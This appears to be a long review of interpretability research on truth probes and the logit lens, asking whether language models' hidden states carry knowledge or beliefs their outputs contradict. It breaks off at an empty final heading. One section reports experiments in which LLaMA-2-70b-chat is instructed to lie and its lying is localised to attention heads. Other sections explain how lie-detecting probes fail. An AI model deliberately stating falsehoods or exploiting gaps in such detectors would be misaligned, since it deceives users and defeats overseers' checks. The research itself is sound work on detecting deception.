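In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied few-shot prompts, which show a model worked examples before the question. Each example paired a text with a label, such as a film review with "positive" or "negative". In some prompts, they permuted the labels, so every text of a given class had the same wrong label. They tested 11 models on 14 classification datasets. After 40 examples, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 percentage points lower with wrong labels than with correct ones. On tasks with more than two labels, it increasingly chose the particular wrong label that the examples had used, which suggests that it was copying them rather than just making more errors.

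Halawi and colleagues then applied the logit lens at every layer. In the early layers, the readings were about equally accurate whether the examples were right or wrong. In GPT-J, the accuracies for right and wrong examples diverged between layers 13 and 14 on almost every dataset. Accuracy then tended to rise with correct examples and fall with wrong ones, a decline the researchers call overthinking.

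Reading GPT-J at layer 16 amounts to switching off everything after it. They also switched off only the attention or only the MLPs in those later layers, with these average accuracies:

| Switched off after layer 16 | Wrong labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| MLPs | 38.0% | 65.8% |
| Attention | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Both | 47.7% | 64.0% |

Late attention therefore accounts for nearly all of the later decline in GPT-J. The gain from stopping early was smaller in the largest GPT-2 (2.7 points) and in GPT-NeoX (0.9 points, less than one standard error).

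By layer 16, the wrong examples have already lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 16 points, so it would be too strong to say that the model has the right answer there and then hides it. The accuracies are also calibrated. With two labels, a reading counts as correct if the right label's probability is higher than its own median over the dataset. If "positive" usually has a probability of 0.002 and has 0.003 on a positive review, the reading is correct, even though hundreds of other words may rank higher. The lens therefore shows that the hidden state leans towards the right label, but not that the model was about to produce it.

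To find out which heads copy the wrong labels, they scored each head by where it attends:

score = A(same) − A(other) / (number of labels − 1),

where A(same) is the head's total attention to the labels of examples in the same class as the new text, and A(other) is its attention to the remaining labels. In a toy dataset, for example, a high-scoring head at "beet" attends to the false label "sport" that follows other vegetables. Halawi and colleagues call such heads false induction heads, after the induction heads that continue a repeated pattern by copying what followed it earlier.

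Setting the outputs of the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J to zero reduced the gap between its accuracy with correct examples and with wrong ones by 38.9% on average, and accuracy with correct examples fell little. Removing five random heads had hardly any effect. The researchers had chosen the heads using only the toy dataset, so the heads' role carries over to other tasks. On that dataset, the heads raised the wrong label's logit by 6.5 more than the right one's. But most of the gap remained after the heads were removed, and when only half of the examples had wrong labels, the reduction averaged about 15%. Other components may copy labels too, or zeroing the heads may have done some damage.

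Halawi and colleagues prefer the lens to a trained probe because a probe can easily learn a simple task from a large hidden state, whereas the lens detects an answer only along a direction that the model's own output step uses. When they replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" on one dataset, readings from early layers were no better than chance, so their accuracy with the original labels had depended on what the model learned about those words in training.

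### Lying on instruction

A model that copies wrong labels might have inferred that the task gives those labels unusual meanings. Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, avoided this ambiguity by telling LLaMA-2-70b-chat to lie about true-or-false statements. They kept only easy statements, which a smaller model from the same family judged correctly with a probability above 0.85. With the best prompts, the large model was right more than 95% of the time when told to be honest and less than 5% of the time when told to lie. Guessing would give about 50%, so a model that is wrong this reliably must first distinguish true statements from false ones.

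Researchers trained two truth probes on the output of every attention head at the last position, one with honest prompts and another with lying prompts, and tested each probe on the other kind of prompt. Up to the early-middle layers, a fair number of probes transferred with up to 90% accuracy. After about layer 23, many probes became less accurate, in some cases falling to 10%, and the directions learned from the two kinds of prompt became nearly opposite.

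A probe with 10% accuracy shows that the information is still present, since reversing its answers would give 90%. When the model lies, its reply is the opposite of the truth, so a late-layer probe trained on honest prompts ends up predicting the reply, while an early-layer probe predicts whether the statement is true.

Campbell and colleagues also copied attention outputs from honest runs into lying runs. Copying all of layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. They then searched on 50 statements to narrow these layers down to 46 heads (0.9% of the model's total), and copying only those heads raised accuracy to 83% on the full set of scientific facts. The same heads also worked with other prompts and topics, but results varied. Accuracy on facts about cities returned to 99% with one prompt, while accuracy on chemical elements reached only 37% with another.

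The reversal comes well before the model writes its answer. Direct logit attribution shows that attention layers before layer 40 contribute almost nothing directly to the choice between "True" and "False", and that most of the contribution comes from layers 45 to 75. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the reversed quantity might be an intention to lie or the answer word itself, rather than a representation of truth. Their experiment also can't distinguish truth from belief, because they chose statements that even a smaller model judges correctly.

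### Miscounted letters

A model's hidden states can hold better information than its answer even when the prompt isn't misleading. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answers were evenly divided between 1, 2 and 3, and the models' accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma base models mostly answered "1", while the LLaMA models spread their answers almost evenly.

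A linear probe at the word's final token nevertheless recovered the correct count more than 80% of the time in most layers, on words that were not in its training data. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was lower at the last position. Using the logit lens on prompts that the model got wrong, Datta and colleagues then tracked this difference through the layers:

gap = p(model's answer) − p(correct answer).

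On average, the final layer widened the gap by about 30 percentage points in Qwen2.5-3B and 7 in LLaMA-3.2-3B. The paper concludes that a few late components suppress the correct count.

The gap is a weak test of suppression, however. If the correct answer's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.20 while the wrong one's rises from 0.01 to 0.50, the gap grows from zero to 0.30 even though the correct answer has become 20 times as likely. And because the sample contains only errors, the gap must be positive at the output. A patching experiment in Qwen2.5-3B provides better evidence. When the researchers copied in the output of one final-layer head from an uncorrupted run, the model consistently favoured the correct count less.

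Another possible explanation for the probe's success is that the probe did the counting itself. If a hidden state encodes the letters in each part of a word, a linear probe can add them up, even if the model hasn't. The probes did best on individual tokens in the earliest layers, which fits this explanation. The models clearly have information about spelling that their answers don't reflect, but they may never have computed the count.

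### Contrasting layers to improve the answer

If the right answer gains support in later layers, subtracting an earlier reading from the final one should make it stand out. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, turned this idea into a decoding method, a rule for choosing the next token. With p(L) for the model's output and p(M) for the logit lens's reading at an earlier layer M, each token v gets the score

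score(v) = ln( p(L)(v) / p(M)(v) ),

and a softmax over the scores gives the new probabilities. The method excludes any token whose output probability is less than a tenth of the top token's. At every step, it chooses M from a range of candidate layers by taking the one whose reading differs most from the output. The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint.

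Chuang and colleagues illustrate the idea with the capital of Washington State. Suppose the output gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.50 and the correct "Olympia" 0.40, while the earlier layer gives them 0.50 and 0.05. The ratio of output to earlier probability is 1 for "Seattle" and 8 for "Olympia", so "Olympia" gets a final probability of 8/9, or 0.89. The exclusion rule is necessary because a nonsense token that rose from 0.00001 to 0.001 would have a ratio of 100, higher than either city's.

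On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, DoLa raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers by 12 to 17 points in four sizes of the original LLaMA. The largest gain was in the 33-billion-parameter model, but that model's share of truthful answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. Its combined score rose because it declined to answer much less often (8% of the time instead of 38%). On FACTOR, which tests whether a model gives the factual continuation of a passage a higher probability than false ones, the gains ranged from 0.2 to 3.7 points.

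The method has not carried over well to other models. *Steering off Course* (2025) found no significant improvement on most measures for any model family tested except the original LLaMA and Pythia, and some scores fell slightly for Qwen 2 7B and Llama 2 70B. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma-7B rose from 31.5% to 36.8% on one TruthfulQA multiple-choice measure, but that Gemma-2-2B scored lower on FACTOR with methods of this kind.

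*Steering off Course* also offers an explanation. In the models it examined, the probabilities of the correct and incorrect tokens both stay low until they rise at the same layer. If the earlier layer in the example had given both cities a probability of 0.05, the ratios would be 10 for "Seattle" and 8 for "Olympia", so the wrong answer would still have the higher ratio.

DoLa also relies on later layers adding facts, but in the experiments with wrong labels they added errors. Contrasting the layers in those experiments would presumably strengthen the copied wrong label. Neither early nor late layers are reliably more accurate, so a decoding rule that always favours one or the other will sometimes amplify a mistake.

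### Choosing among sampled answers

A trained probe can look for signs of correctness in directions that the output step doesn't use. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained linear probes to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones, using the hidden state at the final token of the answer itself. They then sampled 30 answers to each question and let the probe choose. These are the accuracies on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, compared with always taking the most probable next token (greedy decoding) and with taking the most frequent of the 30 answers:

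| Model | Greedy | Most frequent | Probe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63% | 67% | 71% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 69% | 71% | 73% |
| Mistral-7B | 63% | 65% | 62% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66% | 68% | 68% |

The probe did better than a simple vote for the two chat models but not for the two base models. Orgad and colleagues place more weight on questions where a model repeats one wrong answer at least half the time but also gives the right one at least once. For example, when asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral-7B-Instruct answered "Caerleon" 29 times and the correct "Blaenavon" once, and the probe chose "Blaenavon". Across all such questions, the probe was right 53% of the time with this model, compared with 15% for picking one of the 30 answers at random.

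Part of that difference comes from the choice of baseline. A random draw usually returns the frequent wrong answer, whereas picking at random between "Caerleon" and "Blaenavon" would be right half the time. The comparison doesn't include a baseline that ignores frequency. The probe also did worse than the vote on questions that the model usually gets right, with 89% correct against the vote's 99%. It still improved overall accuracy in the chat models by a few points, so it does contain some information that the vote lacks.

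### Measuring hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge so that they can measure a model's outputs and its hidden states on the same scale. For a question with several correct and incorrect candidate answers, a scoring method S has the knowledge score

K = (pairs in which S ranks the correct answer above the incorrect one) / (all correct–incorrect pairs).

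K resembles AUROC, calculated separately for each question. A model has hidden knowledge if some score based on its hidden states gives a higher average K than every score based on its output probabilities.

One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. The table shows how Gemma-2-9B scored six candidates by the probability of generating the answer, the probability of answering "True" when asked whether it is correct, and a linear probe:

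| Candidate | Correct? | Generation | "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |

Two correct and four incorrect candidates make eight pairs. Generation ranks three pairs correctly, the "True" score ranks five and the probe ranks all eight, so K is 0.375, 0.625 and 1 respectively. But the probe scores every candidate below the usual cut-off of 0.5, so it would reject both correct ones. A perfect K therefore doesn't show that the probe would recognise a correct answer judged on its own.

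The full test used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers for each. The probe had the highest average K for all three models and all four relations. Its lead over the best output-based score averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B. For 7.2% of questions, the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the dataset's answer a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked that answer above every incorrect one.

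The probe has an advantage over generation because the researchers supply a candidate answer. It reads the hidden state after the model has processed both the question and the candidate, so it tests whether the model can recognise an answer rather than recall one. Asking the model to verify an answer also tests recognition, and it beat the generation probabilities in every setting. An ordinary follow-up question can therefore recover some of the knowledge that sampling misses. Gekhman and colleagues compared the probe with only a few output-based scores, and a better verification prompt might narrow the gap further.

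Using the probe to choose among 1,000 sampled answers improved accuracy only slightly. It got 23.7% of the questions right, compared with 22.3% for choosing the most probable sampled answer and 21.2% for greedy decoding.

### Why probes and outputs disagree

When a probe is right and the output is wrong, the model may not be withholding an answer it knows. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compares the confidence of probes and outputs in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and distinguishes three kinds of disagreement. In "confabulation", the output is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. In "heterogeneity", the probe and the output do well on different questions. In "deception", the probe is confidently right and the output is confidently wrong. The paper's use of this last label doesn't imply any intention.

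Confident contradictions were rare on two of the three datasets. They were more common on the third, CREAK, a set of true and false assertions, but CREAK also had many cases in which the probe was wrong. GPT-J's output was right on only 50.4% of CREAK, about the level of guessing, while the probe was right on 71.0%. The gap may be due more to the prompt than to withheld knowledge, and Liu and colleagues think that better prompts probably exist.

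They attribute much of the probe's success to better calibration, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. A probe that assigns a probability of 0.55 to the right answer scores better than an output that assigns 0.95 to the wrong one, even though the probe only slightly favors its answer. On science questions, a weighted average of the probe's and output's probabilities did better still. Its accuracy for GPT-J was 90.5%, against 88.6% for the probe and 84.1% for the output. The output must therefore contain some information that the probe misses.

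The probe is also trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the model answers without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the same kind of data, its outputs beat the probe on two of the three datasets, by 6.9 and 4.0 points, and lost by 1.7 on the other. Some of a probe's apparent lead therefore comes from training on the task, which would help any method.

### Two answers to the same sum

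Arithmetic allows a closer test, because a researcher can generate as many problems as needed and always knows the right answer. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B sums of two three-digit numbers with a total below 1,000. They read the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the model writes the first digit of its answer, the hundreds digit. That digit was wrong in all but one of the model's 3,329 errors on about 320,000 sums.

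They trained one set of probes to predict the digit the model would write and another to predict the correct digit. The simplest successful design rests on the observation that the model arranges digits in a circle, like the hours on a clock. It uses two learned directions, w₁ and w₂, to find the hidden state's angle θ on a plane, and converts the angle to a digit:

θ = atan2(w₁ · h, w₂ · h), and digit = 10 θ / 2π.

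These probes, and others based on logistic regression or a small neural network, predicted both digits with more than 90% accuracy in the last few layers. A probe that placed the digits along a straight line failed.

That figure covers correct and incorrect answers together, and the two digits differ only when the model is wrong. But Sun and colleagues split their 800 problems evenly between right and wrong answers. A probe that is right 90% of the time overall must therefore be right on at least 80% of the problems the model got wrong, even if all the probe's mistakes are on those problems. So for most of the model's errors, one hidden state contains enough information to predict both the wrong digit and the right one.

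The probe might, however, do the addition itself, since the hidden states also contain the two numbers being added. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained neural-network probes to read those numbers at layer 5, and the probes recovered each digit with 88% to 100% accuracy. But no probe could reliably predict the first digit of the sum until much deeper layers. If the probes were doing the addition, they should have succeeded as soon as both numbers were readable.

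This control makes it unlikely that the probe does the whole sum, but the probe could still be finishing a sum that the model has partly worked out. Sun and colleagues say their evidence doesn't establish that the model cleanly represents the correct answer. They think it more plausible that the probe refines partial, noisy information that the model's output step fails to decode fully. Suppose the correct total is 598. The hidden state might indicate a number close to 600, with weak evidence that it falls just short. The model writes 6 as the first digit, while a probe trained on hundreds of correct sums gives the weak evidence more weight and predicts 5. Probes read either the model's answer or the correct one from the same hidden states, depending on which they were trained to predict.

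Comparing the two predictions gives an error detector, and the best detectors approached 95% accuracy on the balanced data. They would do less well in ordinary use, because the model gets only about 1% of these sums wrong. At that rate, a detector that correctly classifies 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones would raise about 11 false alarms for every real error it caught. When Sun and colleagues asked the model to redo the steps a detector flagged in word problems, the model corrected at most 11.8% of its errors.

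### Facts the model never learned

In the lying experiment, the early layers probably reflect a belief, because the model distinguishes true statements from false ones whether it is told to be honest or to lie. The sums, letter counts and sampled answers are better described as partial knowledge. A model that rejects "Blaenavon" 29 times out of 30 has no settled belief in that answer, even if a probe can pick it out.

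None of these experiments shows a readout supplying a fact that the model lacks. Gemma 2 2B gets almost 99% of such sums right, and the statements LLaMA lied about were easy. Gekhman and colleagues came closest to testing whether a readout can supply a missing fact, because they added the correct answer to the list of candidates whenever the model had failed to produce it. The probe chose the correct answer from these lists on 32.0% of questions on average, and a wrong one on the rest. We would expect many such errors if the probe depends on what the model has learned, rather than having access to the truth itself.

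## How truth probes are trained, and why their labels leave the target open

Researchers can't look up what a model believes, so they usually train truth probes on labels that record whether each statement is true. The resulting probe may still track the model's beliefs, because those beliefs match the facts on most statements.

### Training on labelled statements

The most direct way to train a truth probe is to fit it to statements labelled true or false, usually reading the hidden state at the final token. A common baseline, according to *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), is logistic regression, which chooses the direction w and the offset b to minimise

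loss = − average of [ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ].

Here y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and p is the probe's probability of "true". A true statement adds 0.11 to the loss if the probe gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probe gives it 0.1, so confident errors influence training most.

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) instead used a small neural network with three hidden layers and the same sigmoid output. Their dataset has 6,084 statements on six topics, including cities, companies and chemical elements. For most topics, they built true statements from a table and false ones by swapping in a value from another row. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" became "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained each network on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

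At the best layer, the classifier's average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B. When OPT-6.7B itself was given a few labelled examples and asked to judge a statement, it was right only 54% of the time. A classifier trained the same way on the embeddings of BERT, an older language model, also reached 54%.

Azaria and Mitchell concluded that language models have an internal representation of whether a statement is true. They argue that a model needs one to predict what comes next. For instance, a text is more likely to correct a misconception after "The sun orbits the Earth" than after a true statement. But no model in their experiments was trying to deceive anyone, so the results are weaker evidence about lying than the paper's title suggests.

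The networks did worse on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7B had written. The best layer gave 64% accuracy with the usual cut-off of 0.5, although its AUROC was 0.76. When the researchers used some of the sentences to choose a new cut-off, which averaged 0.88, accuracy on the rest rose to 71%.

### The difference of class means

A simpler method needs no fitting at all. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, average the hidden states of the true statements, do the same for the false ones, and subtract:

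w = μ(true) − μ(false).

Suppose three true statements have the states (−1, −2), (1, 0) and (3, 2), and three false ones have (−3, −2), (−1, 0) and (1, 2). Truth adds 2 to the first entry. An unrelated feature, perhaps how famous the city is, changes both entries by the same amount. The difference of means is (2, 0), which is exactly the effect of truth. But classifying along this direction with a cut-off at zero gets two of the six statements wrong, because the unrelated feature also changes the first entry.

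Logistic regression would find the direction (1, −1), which cancels the unrelated feature and classifies all six correctly. This direction classifies better than the difference of means but describes less accurately how truth changes the state, because moving a false state along it until the probe classifies the state as true also alters the unrelated feature. Marks and Tegmark therefore use the plain difference of means to find a direction and to test it on new kinds of statement. For new statements of the same kind as the training data, they adjust it with the inverse of the covariance matrix.

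To decide which hidden states to probe, "The Geometry of Truth" copied states from a run on "The city of Toronto is in Canada" into a run on the same sentence about Chicago. States at the end of the sentence, including the full stop, strongly affected whether the model answered "TRUE" or "FALSE". In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, probes trained on these states using comparisons of numbers correctly labelled more than 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Whatever these probes detect is therefore not specific to one topic.

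Marks and Tegmark also checked whether their probes were only detecting how probable a text is. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, but the completed statement is false. On some datasets of statements like this, probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones.

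Finally, they added the probe's direction to the hidden states of false statements to see whether the model would label them true. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, with both probes trained on statements about cities, including negated ones, the difference of means scored 0.85 and logistic regression scored 0.33. The gap was smaller in the largest model.

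Marks and Tegmark concluded that large enough models represent truth along a linear direction. But in their experiments, the difference of means between likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 on the same intervention, even though it classifies true and false statements poorly. A direction's ability to change a model's answer is therefore weak evidence that it represents truth. They also acknowledge that they can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" using only simple, uncontroversial statements.

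### Contrast-consistent search

Labels written by people can be wrong, and for some questions nobody can supply them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) tries to do without labels. Its method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

The method takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No". It records a hidden state for each version. From every "Yes" state it subtracts the average of all the "Yes" states, and it treats the "No" states in the same way, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. It then trains a linear probe with a sigmoid output to minimise

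loss = average of [ ( p(yes) − (1 − p(no)) )² + min( p(yes), p(no) )² ],

where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities that each version is true. The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one. The second penalises the probe for being undecided. Some examples show why the method needs both:

| p(yes), p(no) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
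| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9, 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows have opposite answers but the same loss, so the method can't determine which end of its direction means "true". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues chose whichever end gave the higher accuracy.

Across five models and ten datasets, the method was right 71.2% of the time on average. The models' own answers, adjusted so that each option came up equally often, were right 67.2% of the time, and logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. When the prompt began with questions and wrong answers, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's stayed above 80%. Burns and colleagues presented this as a first step towards detecting a model's knowledge even when its output contradicts it. But they noticed that correct answers at the start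 of the prompt affected the models in much the same way, so the unusual format may have caused the drop, rather than the false content.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that the loss does not single out knowledge. For any yes-or-no property h of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, a probe that sets p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h is perfectly consistent and confident. Its loss is therefore zero, whether or not h has anything to do with truth.

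The same thing happened in practice when Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. Contrast-consistent search did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and in many runs it predicted the added word perfectly. In another experiment, it picked up a fictional character's opinion. The loss may also contribute little to the method's success. Burns and colleagues got 70.1% accuracy by taking the direction in which the differences between "Yes" and "No" states vary most.

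Supervised probes avoid the banana problem, because a random word doesn't predict the labels. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that there is no well-defined way to label what a model knows, as opposed to what people know.

### A thousand statements

Suppose a test set has 1,000 statements, and the model is mistaken about 100 of them. These 100 are the disagreement set, where the model's belief and the ground truth differ. A perfect reader of truth would match all 1,000 labels. A perfect reader of belief would match 900, because it would get every statement in the disagreement set wrong. Two quite different probes could both score 93%:

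| Probe | Correct on the 900 | Correct on the 100 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect truth reader | 900 | 100 | 100% |
| Perfect belief reader | 900 | 0 | 90% |
| Follows most of the mistakes | 900 | 30 | 93% |
| Follows none of the mistakes | 830 | 100 | 93% |

The probe in the third row matches the model's mistaken belief on 70 of the 100 statements. The one in the last row never does, but it makes 70 errors on statements that the model gets right. A probe with 93% accuracy could classify anywhere from 30 to 100 statements in the disagreement set correctly. At 90% or below, it could get all of them wrong. If OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B were mistaken about a tenth of Azaria and Mitchell's statements, the accuracies of 71% and 83% would therefore not show which target their probes had found.

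Larger samples don't help if researchers report only overall accuracy; they also have to identify the model's mistakes and score them separately. Many studies instead remove the mistakes, to make sure the model knows the facts being tested. Marks and Tegmark, for example, chose statements that their models were very likely to understand. This is sensible for finding a truth-related direction, but once every mistake has been removed from the test set, a probe that tracks truth and a probe that tracks the model's beliefs both score 100%.

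### Why belief is the likelier target

Everything in a hidden state comes from the text and the model's weights. Nothing in the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Lyon" shows that it is false, so a probe can classify it as false only by using what the model has learned or facts the probe learned from its training labels. If the model has learned that the tower is in Lyon, the hidden state will probably resemble those of other statements the model treats as true.

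Training on factual labels can even produce an exact belief probe. Suppose that hidden states differ only in whether the model believes the statement, and that the model is mistaken about 10% of the true statements and 10% of the false ones. Writing B(true) and B(false) for the average states of statements the model believes and disbelieves, the class means are

μ(true) = 0.9 B(true) + 0.1 B(false), and μ(false) = 0.1 B(true) + 0.9 B(false),

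so w = 0.8 [ B(true) − B(false) ].

Labels that contradict the model's beliefs shorten the vector without changing its direction, so the probe still points exactly from disbelief to belief. This is an idealised case, because real mistakes probably cluster on obscure subjects, which could tilt the direction.

A probe could still be more accurate than the model's beliefs, either by using information that the model contains but uses poorly or by learning facts from its labels. The first seems to happen with the three-digit sums, where probes predicted the correct digit from states that led the model to write a wrong one. For the second, suppose a model's belief is that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the training set contains several statements saying so, all labelled false. A flexible probe might learn this exception and apply it to a new wording.

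Testing on a new topic largely prevents this kind of success, since labels about cities contain no facts about chemical elements. A control task with random labels measures how much a probe could memorise. Azaria and Mitchell ran a similar check, in which their network fitted 86.4% of its real training labels but only 62.5% of randomly shuffled ones. A network that memorised a quarter of the labels and guessed the rest would also get 62.5%. Azaria and Mitchell infer that their network lacks the capacity to overfit completely and must have found real structure in the data.

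The second part of that inference is stronger than the first. The network has over a million weights in its first layer alone and trained for only five passes through the data, so with longer training it would probably have memorised many more of the shuffled labels. Memorising even a quarter of them would be more than enough to cover the exceptions if a language model were mistaken about a tenth of the statements.

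Even a linear probe can fit arbitrary labels. Hidden states in Llama 2 7B have 4,096 entries, and a linear classifier with that many inputs can almost always fit any labelling of up to 4,096 examples, far more than the 1,458 city statements. The difference of class means is much harder to distort, because each statement contributes only a small share of an average.

### What would count as a belief

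A probe that doesn't track the truth may not be tracking belief either. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested the methods of Azaria and Mitchell and of Burns and colleagues, and found that both fail to generalise in very basic ways. In Marks and Tegmark's account of these findings, Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on statements containing the word "not". The tests used LLaMA 30B, according to a summary titled *Still no lie detector for LLMs*.

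If all the training statements are affirmative, a probe can get every label right by detecting how closely two terms are associated, as "Paris" and "France" are, rather than whether the statement is true. The association is just as strong in "Paris is not in France", which is false. Such a probe could therefore drop from 100% accuracy on affirmative statements to 0% on negated ones, even if the model processes negation correctly. Marks and Tegmark found signs of an association feature in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. In early layers, true and false statements about cities separate in the opposite direction from their negations, and the two directions line up only in later layers. Training on both affirmative and negated statements improved the probes.

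Some critics doubt that language models can have beliefs, because all they do is predict sequences. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of achieving it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in some domains because doing so helps them reproduce. A model might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. Whether any model does so is an empirical question, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that the answer may be no.

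They also explain why the usual ways of measuring belief don't carry over to language models. An economist can let someone choose between getting a dollar if one event happens and getting a dollar if another does, then infer which event the person considers more likely. A language model can't collect the money and may have no preference for it. But researchers can inspect and alter every number inside an open model, which they can't do with a human brain.

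Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for a belief-like representation, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree. The probes discussed so far show why no single one is enough:

| Criterion | What it requires | What else could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Verdicts are mostly right on matters the model should know | Association between a city and its country |
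| Coherence | Verdicts on related statements fit together | The random word "Banana" or "Shed" |
| Uniformity | The same representation works across topics | Whether people commonly believe a claim |
| Use | The model relies on the representation to produce its output | The direction for likely text |

A probe that correctly reads a model's mistaken belief will give a wrong answer, so it makes sense to require accuracy only where the model is probably well informed. The most helpful criterion for separating belief from truth is use, meaning whether the model itself uses the information that the probe reads. If a probe outperforms the model by combining evidence that the model ignores, the probe's answer may be correct, but it isn't the model's belief.

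*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) applied these criteria to whole hidden states and to single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour, but coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on varied data found directions that worked across domains. These results are more encouraging than those from 2023, but because coherence was only moderate, a probe could still be tracking something only loosely related to belief.

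### Statements on which the model has no view

A model can also be ignorant without being mistaken. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, use the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". The statement is false, but a model that has never come across Bissau has no reason to accept or reject it. A probe with only two possible outputs will still classify the statement as true or false.

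Suppose the model is mistaken about only 40 of the 100 statements and has no view on the other 60. A perfect belief reader would get all 40 wrong and, if forced to guess, about 30 of the 60 right. Its accuracy on the 1,000 statements would be 93%, so the 30 correct answers in the earlier table could come from guessing rather than from access to the truth.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad classify a statement as true, false or neither for a model, based on how strongly the model's knowledge supports the statement or its negation. A statement is "neither" if both lack enough support. To get examples of "neither" statements, they invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They combined these with true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, half or nearly half of them negated.

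They also question the habit of reading only the last token. Their method, called sAwMIL, treats each statement as a set of token states and works out which ones carry the signal. To build a detector for "true", it proceeds as follows:

1. It trains a support vector machine, a linear classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between two classes. The classifier learns only that a true statement contains at least one token with the signal, and that other statements contain none.
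2. It picks out the tokens with the highest scores, but only from the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". It labels these positive and all other tokens negative.
3. It trains an ordinary support vector machine on the relabelled tokens.

The method builds similar detectors for "false" and "neither" and converts the three scores into probabilities. Conformal prediction then produces a set of labels that contains the dataset's label with a chosen probability, such as 90%, and a set with two labels indicates uncertainty.

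In tests on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, two-way probes often confidently classified statements about invented things as true or false, even though Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad let these probes answer "neither" when uncertain. The three-way probes did much better, and sAwMIL transferred best to other topics. That comparison favours the three-way probes, because only they had trained on invented names. Steering along sAwMIL's "true" direction also affected the models' support for correct answers more than steering along the difference of means (standardised effects of 0.44 and 0.16).

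Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also conclude that models don't encode truth and falsehood as opposites, because the directions for "true" and "false" were far from opposite. The third class, invented statements, could produce this result by itself. Suppose the average states are (1, 0) for true statements, (−1, 0) for false ones and (0, 3) for invented ones. Truth and falsehood are then exact opposites. But the direction from the average of the other two classes to the true statements is (1.5, −1.5), which is at right angles to the corresponding direction for false statements, (−1.5, −1.5).

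The method also solves only part of the label problem. It can recognise ignorance if made-up names are a good substitute for real things the model hasn't learned about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say this still needs checking, and a probe might simply detect strange spellings. The method doesn't address mistaken beliefs. If a model firmly places Bissau in Congo, the training data still labels that statement "false", and the guarantee from conformal prediction applies to that label rather than to the model's belief.

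### Establishing a belief without the probe

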